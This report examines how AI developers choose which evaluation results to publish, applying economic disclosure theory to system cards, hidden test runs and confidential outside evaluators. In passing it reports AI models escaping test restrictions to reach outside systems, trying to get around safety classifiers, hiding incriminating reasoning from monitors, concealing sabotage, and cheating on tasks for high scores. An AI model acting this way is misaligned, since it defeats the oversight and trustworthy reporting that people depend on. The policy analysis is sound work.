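# Unpublished AI evaluation results and what the public learns about model risks

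## What developers test, what they publish and who else is told

Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities and behaviour that could cause serious harm, then decide how much of the results to publish. In such a test, usually called an evaluation, an evaluator gives the model a series of tasks, scores what it does, and draws a conclusion about the model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. An evaluation is internal if the developer runs it, or has someone run it on its behalf, and holds the results. Most evaluations are internal. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July of that year, that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

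A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests and safeguards. Outsiders find evaluation results mainly in system cards. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now set some minimum duties, but in most cases the developer still chooses which results to include. The public information environment is everything that outsiders can learn about model risks from system cards, independent tests, regulators or the press. The two main questions are whether the developer's freedom to choose leaves that environment poorer, and whether it helps or hurts when a developer shows its results in confidence to a few outsiders.

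### Three kinds of test

The AAIMES Network is an international group of government testing institutes. Its guide *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes tests of a model's capabilities, alignment and safeguards.

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. Evaluators often test a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, so that refusals do not hide an ability. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability and concluded in its *Safety overview* (2026) that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This made Astra the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity on the company's own scale.

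Alignment tests examine how a model tends to behave when nobody asks it to misbehave, such as whether it stays within its instructions or deceives the person it works for. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding tool, and counted how often the model's behaviour was flagged. Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

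Safeguards are the protections around a dangerous ability, such as trained refusals and filters that block certain requests. Evaluators test them by trying to get past them, often with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model drop its restrictions. Before OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, it observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance", according to its own account, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The company said it adjusted how readily the models refuse high-risk requests.

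### The path of one result

OpenAI published that jailbreak finding. Someone could have stopped it at several points on the way, and the same is true of any result.

Developers can choose not to run a test. Anthropic writes that it may skip expensive work, such as uplift trials, for models that do not advance the frontier of capability. Uplift trials are experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Developers also save several snapshots of a model during training and test more than one of them. Anthropic reports only on the final snapshot of Opus 5 unless it specifies otherwise, so results from earlier snapshots can routinely stay inside the company without anyone intending to hide them.

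The first person to learn of a result is the internal evaluator, a member of the developer's staff who runs such tests or sees their results. The evaluator may repeat the test, decide that it was faulty, or leave the result out of the summary that goes to managers.

Managers then make the release decision. Anthropic bases its final determination on the version it plans to release and on the trend across earlier snapshots. OpenAI changed its models because of the bad jailbreak result. After such a change, a developer could drop the old figure from the record just because it describes a version that no customer will use. Managers may also judge a result too small to matter. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had seen increases in certain misaligned behaviours, including the ability to conceal sabotage, and decided that none of them affected its assessment. It published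 both the finding and the judgement, though it could have published only the judgement.

Whoever edits the system card also chooses which numbers to print, which earlier model to compare them with, and how to word the findings. Developers do use this document to report bad news. OpenAI disclosed that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the company's monitoring systems read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in tests of agentic work, without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model the company evaluated. These examples show that developers publish some unfavourable results, but readers cannot tell what share, because they have no list of the tests that a company ran.

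Some results also go to people outside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a private organisation. Outside evaluators like these need the developer's permission to access a model before its release. An embedded evaluator would have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents while remaining independent of it. An outside or embedded evaluator who sees private results is an informed intermediary, a party between the holder of information and the public, much like a stock analyst between a company and its investors. The developer can hold a result back by refusing access or permission to publish, and the evaluator can also withhold it. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to prepare different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies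 such as governments, and for the developer, and to keep jailbreak methods from the public. Outside evaluators also do not always publish quickly. The UK institute has tested frontier systems since November 2023, and it describes its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as its first public analysis of the trends in that work.

Regulators receive some information that the public does not, including confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Developers write these summaries, and regulators decide, within the law, how much to pass on.

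The public gets what is left, and its other sources are the press and tests that need nobody's permission, because anyone can buy access to a released model. The startup Gray Swan says it pays for its own public assessments and controls the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. It measured how often models cheat on a task to get a high score, and found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in the spring of 2026. Its investigators got past the safeguards of each in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Although it is independent of the developers, the GAO did not name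 the platforms in its detailed findings, and it kept its prompts and methods secret. It released the report, dated 16 October, to the public on 18 November.

### Results and incidents

An evaluation result is the answer to a question that an evaluator set. Incidents are events, and some happen while an evaluation is running. During internal cybersecurity research in July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) got around their restrictions and reached systems outside the test, including some belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This break-in was an incident, separate from the evaluation result, which was how well the agents did on the exercise.

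Public discussion mixes test results with incidents. eWeek's article *GPT-6 Astra* treats the July break-in as context for the launch of Astra, which was not involved. Developers mix them as well, often with good reason. In its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of all its models that draws on test results, Anthropic expressed more uncertainty because of recently disclosed incidents in cyber evaluations. The alignment chapter of the Opus 5 system card includes a third kind of evidence, from monitoring Anthropic's own use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to reach a service illegitimately.

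Unlike most poor test scores, an incident may have a victim outside the company who can speak up, and it may fall under a law that requires a report. The incidents that became public late are therefore evidence of how developers handle bad news, but a weak guide to how many bad test results never became public.

### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. Several earlier writers limited the term to systems available only to the developer. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue against that limit in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, because a model that customers can buy may also be doing sensitive work in-house. They focus instead on whether the model does AI research, generates training data, runs evaluations or maintains the systems that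 support this work. A misaligned or compromised model doing such work could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data, even if it had never been on sale.

Gray Swan and the GAO could test the chatbots because they were public, but outsiders cannot do the same with a model that runs only on its developer's own machines. System cards are of limited help because they normally appear at release. OpenAI's card for Astra has a section on internal deployment, as do its cards for the later models, including the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), but internal use has already begun by the time the cards appear. A model that the company never releases may never have a card. Charnock and colleagues add that even a full report would be hard to check from outside. As exceptions, they cite Anthropic, which published detailed test results for its Mythos model before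 releasing it, and a joint assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models.

The gap between public and private models may be growing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Mills also reported that people inside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The researchers quoted are anonymous, so outsiders cannot verify the details. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If the companies kept these models internal, outsiders could examine the models with the most serious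 test results only by invitation.

### The case for publishing and the reasons for holding back

One argument for publishing evaluation results is that customers, legislators and other researchers make decisions that depend on what a model can do, and they need to know a test's methods and limits as well as its score. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on other questions of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better. Publication also lets other people repeat a test and find its flaws. Charnock and colleagues expect it to improve companies' conduct too, since anyone can check a company's later behaviour against its published claims.

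Developers and evaluators give several reasons for withholding information. One is the risk of misuse, because a full account of a successful jailbreak shows readers how to repeat it, and some test sets contain questions and answers about making weapons. Another is trade secrecy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list model architecture, training methods and the design of safeguards among the things a competitor could copy. Charnock and colleagues add that news that one firm is shifting computing power towards internal research could push its rivals to speed up. Publishing a test's questions can also make the test less useful, because they may end up in the training data of later models, whose scores are then poor evidence of how they would handle anything new.

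The remaining reasons for secrecy concern the developer's own interests. Bucknall and colleagues note that secrecy about training data can shield a company from copyright claims. Publishing results that point to weak safeguards may bring bad press or a regulator's attention.

### Worse than what?

Whether unpublished results degrade public information depends on which alternative we compare the present with and on what "degrade" means. It could mean that the public gets too little information, gets a slanted selection of it, or gets it too late.

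Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests in January, and the model passes eight and fails two. In March the developer publishes only the eight passes. The amount of information is then eight results out of ten. The slant is the difference between the picture the published results give and the picture all the results would give. Here, the published results show a failure rate of zero when the true rate is 20%, although no published figure is false. The disclosure lag is the time between when the developer learns a result and when the public does. If the two failures become public in September, the lag is eight months for them and two months for the passes. A customer who chose the model in May could have seen only the passes.

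Had the developer published all ten results in March, the public would also have seen the two failures, which mattered most. But the public is no less informed than if the developer had never run those two tests, because it would have read the same eight passes. It may even be safer, since a developer that knows of a fault can repair it. If having to publish results makes firms less willing to look for faults, more disclosure could mean that fewer faults are found. Charnock and colleagues mention the danger that pressure to disclose internal practices could discourage a developer from examining them closely, for fear of having to publish what it finds.

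The remaining comparison is between showing the two failures to an outside evaluator in confidence and telling nobody outside. In both cases, the published record may show eight passes and no failures. The evaluator may press for a repair or a franker system card, which would help. But confidential disclosure could equally do harm if readers take the evaluator's involvement as a sign that all is well, or if the developer feels free to publish less because somebody outside already knows.

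## Theory: when a firm that may stay silent reveals bad news

A developer that publishes eight passes and withholds two failures gains only if readers don't allow for missing results. Economists have studied the same problem since about 1980, with sellers in place of developers. Their basic result is that withholding should not work, because readers who know the developer could have published more will assume the worst about whatever is missing. A developer that foresees this will publish everything, an outcome economists call unraveling. Unraveling depends on conditions that AI testing often fails to meet, and how much a developer can hide depends on which condition fails.

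### How silence unravels

Suppose five developers each have one model, and the models' true safety scores are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each developer knows its own model's score and can either publish it with proof, at no cost, or say nothing. It cannot publish a false score. Customers pay in proportion to the score they expect, so every developer wants its model to look as safe as possible.

If all five stay silent, customers expect the average, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 do better by publishing, so they publish. Customers then know that a silent developer has 20, 40 or 60, and they expect 40. Now the developer with 60 publishes. That leaves 20 and 40, with an average of 30, so the developer with 40 publishes too. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, so customers know its score even though it hasn't published it.

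Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, applied the argument to a seller with no rivals and no repeat customers, because that seller has the most to gain from misleading people. His example is a closed box that might hold anything from no apples to 100. A label promising at least six apples must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have printed seven and charged more. A box with no label must be empty. Buyers can work this out without any experience of the seller, just by asking who would profit from such a label. If a system card reports only that a model stayed below some danger threshold, a reader who applies Grossman's reasoning would place the model just below it.

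Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the result with an argument about averages. A seller can always publish its exact data, so it will publish something else only if that leaves buyers with an estimate at least as high as the truth. But buyers who understand how the seller behaves cannot be too optimistic on average. If their estimates are never too low, and are not too high on average, they must be correct every time, so the seller conceals nothing that matters to the buyer.

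Grossman distinguishes laws that require disclosure from laws against lying, and if his conditions held, a law against lying would be enough. Ross argued in 1979 that firms' own incentives to disclose make mandatory disclosure neither necessary nor desirable (cited in Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023, *Disclosing to Informed Traders*). The case for making AI developers report their results therefore depends partly on whether the conditions hold for AI tests. For them to hold, the public must know that the firm has evidence, be able to check what it publishes, and be sceptical when it stays silent. Publishing must also be free, and the same results must be good news to everyone whose opinion matters to the firm.

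### The firm may have no evidence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. He answered that investors cannot be sure the manager has a forecast, so a manager with a bad one can pass for a manager with none. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended the model.

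A simple example shows how much this doubt helps a developer. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a developer has a test result with probability q, regardless of how safe its model is. A developer with no result cannot prove that it has none. Let t be readers' estimate of a silent developer's score. A developer gains by publishing a result above t and by withholding one below t, so t is also the cut-off for silence.

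To find t, we average over everyone who is silent. A share 1 − q of all developers has no result, and their models average ½. A share q·t has a result below the cut-off, and those models average t/2. Readers' estimate must equal the average of the two groups together:

t = [(1 − q)·½ + q·t·(t/2)] / [(1 − q) + q·t]

Multiplying out and doubling both sides gives

q·t² + 2(1 − q)·t − (1 − q) = 0

and the positive solution simplifies to t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)). If half of developers have a result, the cut-off is 0.414. If 90% have one, it is 0.240.

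| Chance that a developer has a result (q) | Cut-off for silence (t) | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a result | Share of all developers that hide a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.487 | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.414 | 29% | 21% |
| 75% | 0.333 | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.240 | 68% | 22% |
| 99% | 0.091 | 90% | 9% |

As q rises, developers hide only increasingly bad results, and readers grow more suspicious of silence. But more developers also have bad results to hide, so the share that hides one (last column) is about the same when q is 90% as when it is 50%. More testing does not by itself reduce concealment, at least until nearly every developer tests.

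Revealing that a particular developer ran a test works much faster, because it raises q to 1 for that developer and lowers the cut-off to zero, even though nobody has published a score. A complete list of the tests a company ran would have this effect if readers trusted it to be complete. The list would also help developers that have no result. When q is 90%, readers treat an untested model as if it scored 0.240, although untested models average 0.5.

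Whether the public knows that an AI developer has evidence depends on the test. OpenAI has published a conclusion about Astra's hacking ability, so the public can tell that it has results. The public can be less sure about uplift trials, which developers may skip, and about tests of early snapshots and models that are never released. In those cases, a developer with a bad result can stay silent and plausibly appear never to have run the test.

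Sometimes readers can tell from a document that the firm has information and has chosen to withhold it. Banerjee and colleagues mention redacted contracts as an example. By the same logic, a system card with a blacked-out passage is better for readers than one that leaves the subject out, because they at least learn that a result exists.

Outside news can also expose a hidden result. Jung and Kwon suggest that if investors learn bad news for themselves, and managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared, investors can tell that the managers had been withholding that information. Suppose an outside tester such as Gray Swan reports a high cheating rate for a model, and the developer replies the next day with a lower figure from a test dated two months earlier. The lower figure may be correct, but readers now know that the developer had withheld it. In Banerjee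 and colleagues' model of disclosure, better-informed investors are better at detecting whether a manager has information, which makes managers with bad news more willing to disclose it.

### Publishing has a cost

Even a firm that everyone knows to have evidence may stay silent if publishing is expensive. Verrecchia (1983) modelled this case with a fixed cost of disclosure. Suppose that, in the example above, every developer has a result and publishing costs the equivalent of 0.1 on the safety scale. Models below the cut-off t go unreported and average t/2. A developer at the cut-off is indifferent between publishing and silence, so t − 0.1 = t/2 and t = 0.2. Readers therefore know that the silent developers are the worst fifth, but cannot tell them apart.

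Costs and doubt reinforce each other. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an equation that combines Dye's doubt about whether a developer has a result with a fixed cost of publishing. In that equation, if 90% of developers have a result and publishing costs 0.1, the cut-off is 0.354, compared with 0.240 when publishing is free.

Publishing AI results usually has disclosure costs, such as the risks of misuse, copied trade secrets and spoiled tests. Bertomeu and colleagues call it a common mistake to say that these costs imply silence. All firms can still disclose if each firm's cost is no greater than the amount by which its news beats the worst possible news, so the outcome depends on which firms bear the costs.

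Three versions of the example show the difference. In each, every developer has a result, and the cost averages 0.1 across all of them.

- If the cost is the same for everyone, the worst 20% stay silent.
- If the cost rises with safety, from nothing for the least safe model to 0.2 for the safest, nobody stays silent.
- If the cost rises with danger, from nothing for the safest model to 0.2 for the least safe, the worst 29% stay silent.

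Publishing an account of a dangerous ability helps attackers more the more dangerous the ability is. Bad press and attention from regulators also increase with the danger. The need to protect trade secrets may not, since a developer can have as much to protect in a safe model as in an unsafe one. On balance, the drawbacks of publishing AI results are probably greatest for the results that the public most needs.

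This argument is a weaker defence of complete silence than it looks. Most of the misuse risk comes from publishing the method, such as the text of a jailbreak or the steps of an attack. A developer can usually publish a failure rate, or at least disclose that it ran the test, without revealing the method. Any harm from publishing only the rate, such as embarrassment, would fall mostly on the developer.

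Bertomeu and colleagues also let the cost of publishing vary in ways that only the firm can see. A firm with good news may then stay silent because its cost is high, while a firm with a low cost may publish bad news. They fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts and found many negative surprises, which the older models with a fixed cost rule out. AI developers publish bad news too, as Anthropic did about Opus 5.5's refusals. In a simple cut-off model, publishing an unflattering result would suggest that little worse was hidden, but when costs vary and outsiders cannot see them, it shows only that the cost of publishing that result was low enough.

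The same work suggests that unraveling is less reliable. Some markets have more than one stable outcome. Every firm may disclose because readers treat silence as the worst possible news, or some firms may stay silent because readers judge silence less harshly. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the second outcome is more plausible wherever it exists. The firms that would benefit from a less harsh interpretation of silence can propose it, and the proposal is credible because exactly those firms would make it.

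Outside information can have the opposite effect when firms stay silent because disclosure is costly. Banerjee and colleagues find that better-informed investors make disclosure less likely in the version of their model where everyone knows the manager is informed but disclosure is costly. The result depends on the price that cautious traders demand for risk, so it may not carry over to AI customers. Still, it means that independent testing will not always push developers to publish. It should help most when silent developers are relying on outsiders not knowing whether they ran the test.

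### What readers can check, suspect and understand

Grossman's sellers cannot lie, because anyone can check what they claim, such as the weight of a diamond or the number of oranges in a box. Nobody can easily check a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. Outsiders can check only some AI results. They can rerun a public test on a model that is on sale, but not on a helpful-only version or on a model that runs only inside the company.

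Grossman shows that when buyers cannot check quality, a guarantee can take the place of proof. A lawyer, for example, can charge much less for a lost case than for a won one. If a seller offers less than a full guarantee, buyers conclude that the product is worse than it looks and do not buy. The guarantee must depend on an event that both sides can easily observe, such as a breakdown or a lost case. An AI model's worst harms may fall on people who never bought it and may be hard to trace to it, so a guarantee to customers would cover only part of the risk.

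The argument also depends on readers being suspicious. Milgrom describes his buyers' attitude as "extreme skepticism". Suppose a share n of readers take silence to mean an average model, with a score of 0.5, while the rest reason as Milgrom's buyers do. If every developer has a result and publishing is free, the cut-off becomes n/(1 + n). If half of readers are trusting, the worst third of developers stay silent. A specialist who reads every system card may reason much like Milgrom's buyers, but a customer who has never seen one is unlikely to notice that a test is missing. Experiments are needed to find out how suspicious ordinary people are.

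The argument also assumes that the sender always prefers a higher estimate of quality, as Milgrom's salesman does because his commission rises with sales. This assumption often fails for dangerous-capability tests, because readers may want different things. A result showing that a model can find unknown security flaws is bad news to a regulator and good news to a company that wants its own software checked. A developer might publish the result to win customers or hide it to avoid restrictions, so readers cannot tell from silence alone whether the missing result showed a strong or weak capability. The assumption holds better for tests of safeguards, since few customers would pay more for a model because its filters are easy to get past.

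Even willing and suspicious readers may misread a report. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, study a firm that knows its own value exactly and must pay to disclose it, while investors receive the report with random error. In their model, every firm discloses when the cost is small, even though investors may misread the report. Because of the error, investors cannot fully separate a weak firm that discloses from a stronger one, so the weak firm gets some credit it does not deserve. If it stayed silent, investors would take it for one of the very worst.

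At higher costs, their model has two possible outcomes, one with much disclosure and one with little. In the first, a rise in the cost leads more firms to disclose, because the benefit of disclosing has to grow to match the cost. That benefit grows only when silence becomes a worse sign, which happens when only the very worst firms stay silent.

This condition does not hold for AI tests. System cards are long and technical, and few readers can judge the details that many of the results depend on. If the theoretical model is a fair guide, this confusion may encourage developers to publish more, but the public is not necessarily better informed. A developer with mediocre results publishes them because readers will struggle to tell them from good ones. The number of results in system cards is therefore a poor measure of how much the public has learned.

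### Hidden runs and the best of several

The argument so far assumes that each developer has a single test result. In practice, a developer can rerun a test on another snapshot of the model or with different prompts, and each run is another chance of a good score.

If a test flags a dangerous model in 60% of runs, each run has a 40% chance of coming out clean. The chance that four independent runs all flag the model is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so a developer that runs the test four times in private has about an 87% chance of getting at least one clean run. It can then publish that genuine result in a report that contains nothing false.

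Readers' conclusions should depend on what they know about the number of runs. Suppose that half of all models are dangerous, and that the test flags a safe model in only 10% of runs. A clean run is mildly reassuring to a reader who knows that the developer ran the test once, because it lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 50% to 31%.

Now suppose the reader knows that the developer did four runs and could have published them all, but published only one. If a second run had been clean, the developer would have published that too. The reader therefore concludes that the test flagged the other three, and puts the chance of danger at 99%, even though the same published run was reassuring in the previous case.

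Limited space weakens this result. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N observations, and shows that the seller reports the best k. The buyer expects this and assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. If the card has room for one run out of four, a clean run lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of danger only from 50% to 47%. The published run is almost worthless as evidence because the firm could pick it from four, but the reader knows this and is not deceived.

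A firm can deceive readers who do not know how much data it has. Milgrom mentioned this case but did not explore it. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) analyzes it for firms with large datasets. If readers know how much data the firm has, attempts to mislead them unravel as before. If readers do not know, firms with bad results withhold some of them so that the remaining data looks like the complete data of a better firm.

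Suppose, in the four-run example, that readers think a developer is equally likely to have run the test once or four times, and that developers may publish as many runs as they like. A developer with one clean run out of four shows only that run, and so looks like a developer that tested once and passed. A developer with two clean runs out of four also shows only one, because publishing both would reveal that it had run the test four times, and readers would ask what happened to the other two. A reader who allows for this should put the chance of danger at 53% after seeing a single clean run.

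This hurts the honest developer that ran the test once. Its full record puts the chance of danger at 31%, but readers cannot tell it from the others and treat it as 53%. The developer with one clean run in four gains the most, because its full record would put the chance of danger at 99%. Gao finds more generally that readers' suspicion hurts developers with little data or good news, while those with bad news and plenty of data benefit. A firm can imitate a better one more easily when readers are less certain how much data it has.

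For AI tests, readers usually do not know N, because they have no list of the runs or snapshots behind a result. N is also hard to define, because a developer may abandon a run when the software crashes or decide after a bad score that the test was faulty, and outsiders would need to know which happened. As Gao observes, it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete, and even under mandatory rules a firm largely decides which observations are admissible. A developer could address much of the problem by stating, before testing, how many runs it will make and what would disqualify one, and then publishing the totals.

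Four runs give a better estimate than one if the developer reports all four, so repeated testing is not itself the fault. Real runs are seldom fully independent, since a model that fails a prompt once is likely to fail it again. Repeating the same test therefore yields fewer lucky results than the 87% figure suggests. Varying the prompts or the snapshot gives a developer more chances of a lucky result.

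### When the bad news comes out

The models so far cover whether a firm discloses, while Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, study when. In their model, a hidden state switches at random between good and bad. At some unknown date, a sender receives one piece of evidence about the state at that moment and then chooses when, if ever, to publish it. The sender always wants the audience to think well of the current state.

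If readers can verify the date of the evidence, the sender publishes good news at once, because waiting cannot make it look more recent. The sender delays bad news until publishing it would no longer lower readers' opinion of the current state. Old bad evidence does less damage because the state may have improved since. Publishing its only piece of evidence also stops readers from treating the sender's silence as a bad sign.

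Without verifiable dates, the sender may hold back even good news so that it can later pass off an old result as new. Bad news may come out in bursts after long delays, or never. Verifiable dates speed up the release of good news and help bad news come out, but bad news still comes out late. If a bad state is permanent, the sender never publishes bad evidence, with or without verifiable dates.

AI models change in much the way this theory requires, because developers retrain them and adjust their safeguards. A developer has less to lose from reporting a weakness once it can say that a later version fixed it. OpenAI reported the jailbreak regressions in its GPT-6.2 models together with news of an adjustment, which fits this pattern, although one case is weak evidence. The more worrying prediction concerns flaws that nobody knows how to repair. A developer gains nothing by waiting to report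 such a flaw, but it also has no good time to publish. Publishing the test date and model snapshot with each result would provide the dates the theory requires and at least let readers measure the delay.

The model assumes that the sender has only one piece of evidence, though a developer may have hundreds, and that no news arrives from anyone else. Kolb and Zhou describe an earlier model, by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, in which public news arrives from outside while the firm is deciding whether to publish. The firm then has another reason to wait, because if the outside news is very favourable, it may never need to publish its own.

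## Theory: telling an informed intermediary instead of the public

A developer with two failed tests can publish the results, keep them private, or show them to an outside evaluator in confidence. Economists have modeled similar intermediaries, including the stock analyst whom a company briefs, the certifier whom a seller pays, and the colleague who receives evidence and decides what to pass on. Some of these intermediaries leave the public better informed and others tell it almost nothing, depending largely on whether they publish and who pays them.

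### An analyst who always publishes

*The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2020) adds a stock analyst to Dye's model, in which investors cannot be sure whether a manager has any evidence. The analyst may discover the same information as the manager and always publishes it truthfully. Investors then price the firm based on whatever information has been disclosed.

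The manager's choice matters only when the analyst finds nothing, because otherwise the news comes out anyway. She publishes if her news is better than what investors assume about a firm when neither she nor the analyst has reported anything. The analyst therefore influences her only by changing that assumption.

If the analyst mostly learns what the manager already knows, perhaps by talking to her staff, then silence from both suggests that the manager has no result, because the analyst would probably have found it. Investors therefore judge silence less harshly, and managers with mediocre news start to withhold it. This is called crowding out, where one source discloses less because people expect another source to disclose.

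The opposite happens if the analyst mostly learns things the manager does not know, such as news about competitors. The analyst's silence then makes it more likely that the manager has the information and is hiding it. Investors judge her more harshly, so she publishes more.

Frenkel and colleagues express the condition as a ratio:

m = (1 − g_U) / (1 − g_I)

Here g_I is the chance that the analyst finds the information when the manager has it, and g_U is the chance when the manager does not. If m is above 1, the firm discloses less than it would with no analyst. Frenkel and colleagues expect this for clinical trials and oil drilling, where an analyst is unlikely to know the results before the company does. An AI developer's private tests are similar, at least if the evaluator reads the developer's results and runs no tests of its own.

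In this model, the public ends up better informed even when the analyst crowds out the firm's own disclosure. The managers who stop disclosing have news close to the cut-off, which is also what investors estimate a silent firm to be worth, so investors are only slightly wrong about these firms. The analyst also reports on firms with the worst news, about which investors were most mistaken. Frenkel and colleagues prove that the analyst reduces both the average squared gap between a firm's price and its value and the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell shares.

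Studies of stock markets support both parts of the result. Frenkel and colleagues cite research on firms that lost analysts when brokerages merged or closed. These firms gave investors more earnings guidance, which is consistent with crowding out. The extra guidance made up for only part of the loss, and the firms' shares were still harder to trade than before.

### An evaluator with and without permission to publish

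The favourable result depends on an analyst who publishes, but an AI evaluator may have promised not to. The safety scores in the earlier Dye example can show how much this matters. The numbers below are an original calculation using the pricing formula from Frenkel and colleagues' paper.

As before, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 90% of developers have a result, and publishing is free. With no evaluator, developers withhold scores below 0.240. This example adds an evaluator who sees only what the developer knows and publishes any result with probability r, whether the result is good or bad.

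Two groups of models then go unreported. The 10% of developers with no result have models that average ½. Among the 90% with a result, a share t falls below the cut-off, and the evaluator leaves a share 1 − r of those unpublished. Their models average t/2. Readers' estimate of an unreported model must equal the average of both groups:

t = [0.1·½ + 0.9·(1 − r)·t·(t/2)] / [0.1 + 0.9·(1 − r)·t]

which simplifies to

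0.45(1 − r)t² + 0.1t − 0.05 = 0

Setting r to zero gives the old cut-off of 0.240. If the evaluator publishes half the time, the cut-off rises to 0.299, so developers publish less.

However, far fewer bad results stay hidden. Without an evaluator, 24.0% of developers with a result hide it. With one, 29.9% try to, but the evaluator publishes half of those results, so 14.9% stay hidden. The evaluator exposes half of the results below 0.240, which reduces the hidden share by 12.0 percentage points. Crowding out raises it by 2.9 points, because half of the results between 0.240 and 0.299, which developers would publish if there were no evaluator, stay hidden.

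Now suppose readers still believe that the evaluator publishes half the time, but its contract forbids it to publish anything. Developers use the same cut-off of 0.299, because it depends on what readers believe. With nobody to expose them, all 29.9% stay hidden. Readers rate an unreported model at 0.299, but they are too optimistic. Developers with no result make up 10% of the total and average 0.5, while those hiding one make up 26.9% (0.9 × 0.299) and average 0.149. The true average is therefore

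(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.269 × 0.149) / (0.1 + 0.269) = 0.244

| Evaluator | Cut-off, and readers' rating of an unreported model | True average of unreported models | Share of developers' results that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 0.240 | 24.0% |
| Sees the developer's results and publishes half | 0.299 | 0.299 | 14.9% |
| Sees them and publishes none, though readers expect half | 0.299 | 0.244 | 29.9% |
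| Runs its own tests, and finds and publishes half of all scores | 0.240 | 0.240 | 12.0% |

By Frenkel and colleagues' squared-error measure, the evaluator who publishes half the time reduces readers' average error by 15% compared with no evaluator, while the gagged evaluator increases it by 6%. This increase is small because readers also judge developers that really have no result less harshly, which partly offsets their mistake about the others.

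The harm comes from readers' false belief that the evaluator is free to publish what it finds. If everyone knew it was gagged, they would ignore it, and the cut-off would return to 0.240. A system card could create that false belief by naming an outside evaluator without giving the evaluator's terms. A developer veto over publication has much the same effect as a gag, because the developer would veto the results it wants to hide.

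The last row of the table shows the value of independent testing. The evaluator in that row is just as likely to find a model's score when the developer has no result as when it has one. Silence then carries no extra information about the developer, so m is 1 and nothing is crowded out.

A penalty for silence could also offset the crowding out, but only if the evaluator is free to disclose what it finds. In an extension of their model, Frenkel and colleagues assume that a manager suffers a legal or reputational penalty if the analyst reveals information the manager withheld, and that the penalty grows with investors' suspicion that the manager knew. In the example with r at 0.5, a penalty worth 0.1 on the safety scale would lower the cut-off from 0.299 to 0.208, which is below its level without an evaluator.

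The calculation ignores anything the evaluator achieves in private, such as persuading the developer to repair the model before release. It also assumes that the evaluator interprets every result correctly. Frenkel and colleagues find that a less accurate analyst still improves public information, but only under extra assumptions.

The example also assumes an evaluator is present, but in practice the developer can decline to invite one. The literature review in *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1985 model by Matthews and Postlewaite in which a seller does not yet know the quality of its product. The seller takes a test if it may keep the result private, but refuses if it must disclose the result. The model suggests that a developer who can turn evaluators away might do so if they were sure to publish. An evaluator's right to publish would therefore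 be more useful if developers also had a duty to admit evaluators.

### Knowledge that ends up in a share price

Companies commonly briefed favoured analysts and investors privately until the United States restricted the practice in 2000 with Regulation Fair Disclosure. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022), in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness*, ask whether such briefings can leave the market better informed than publication would.

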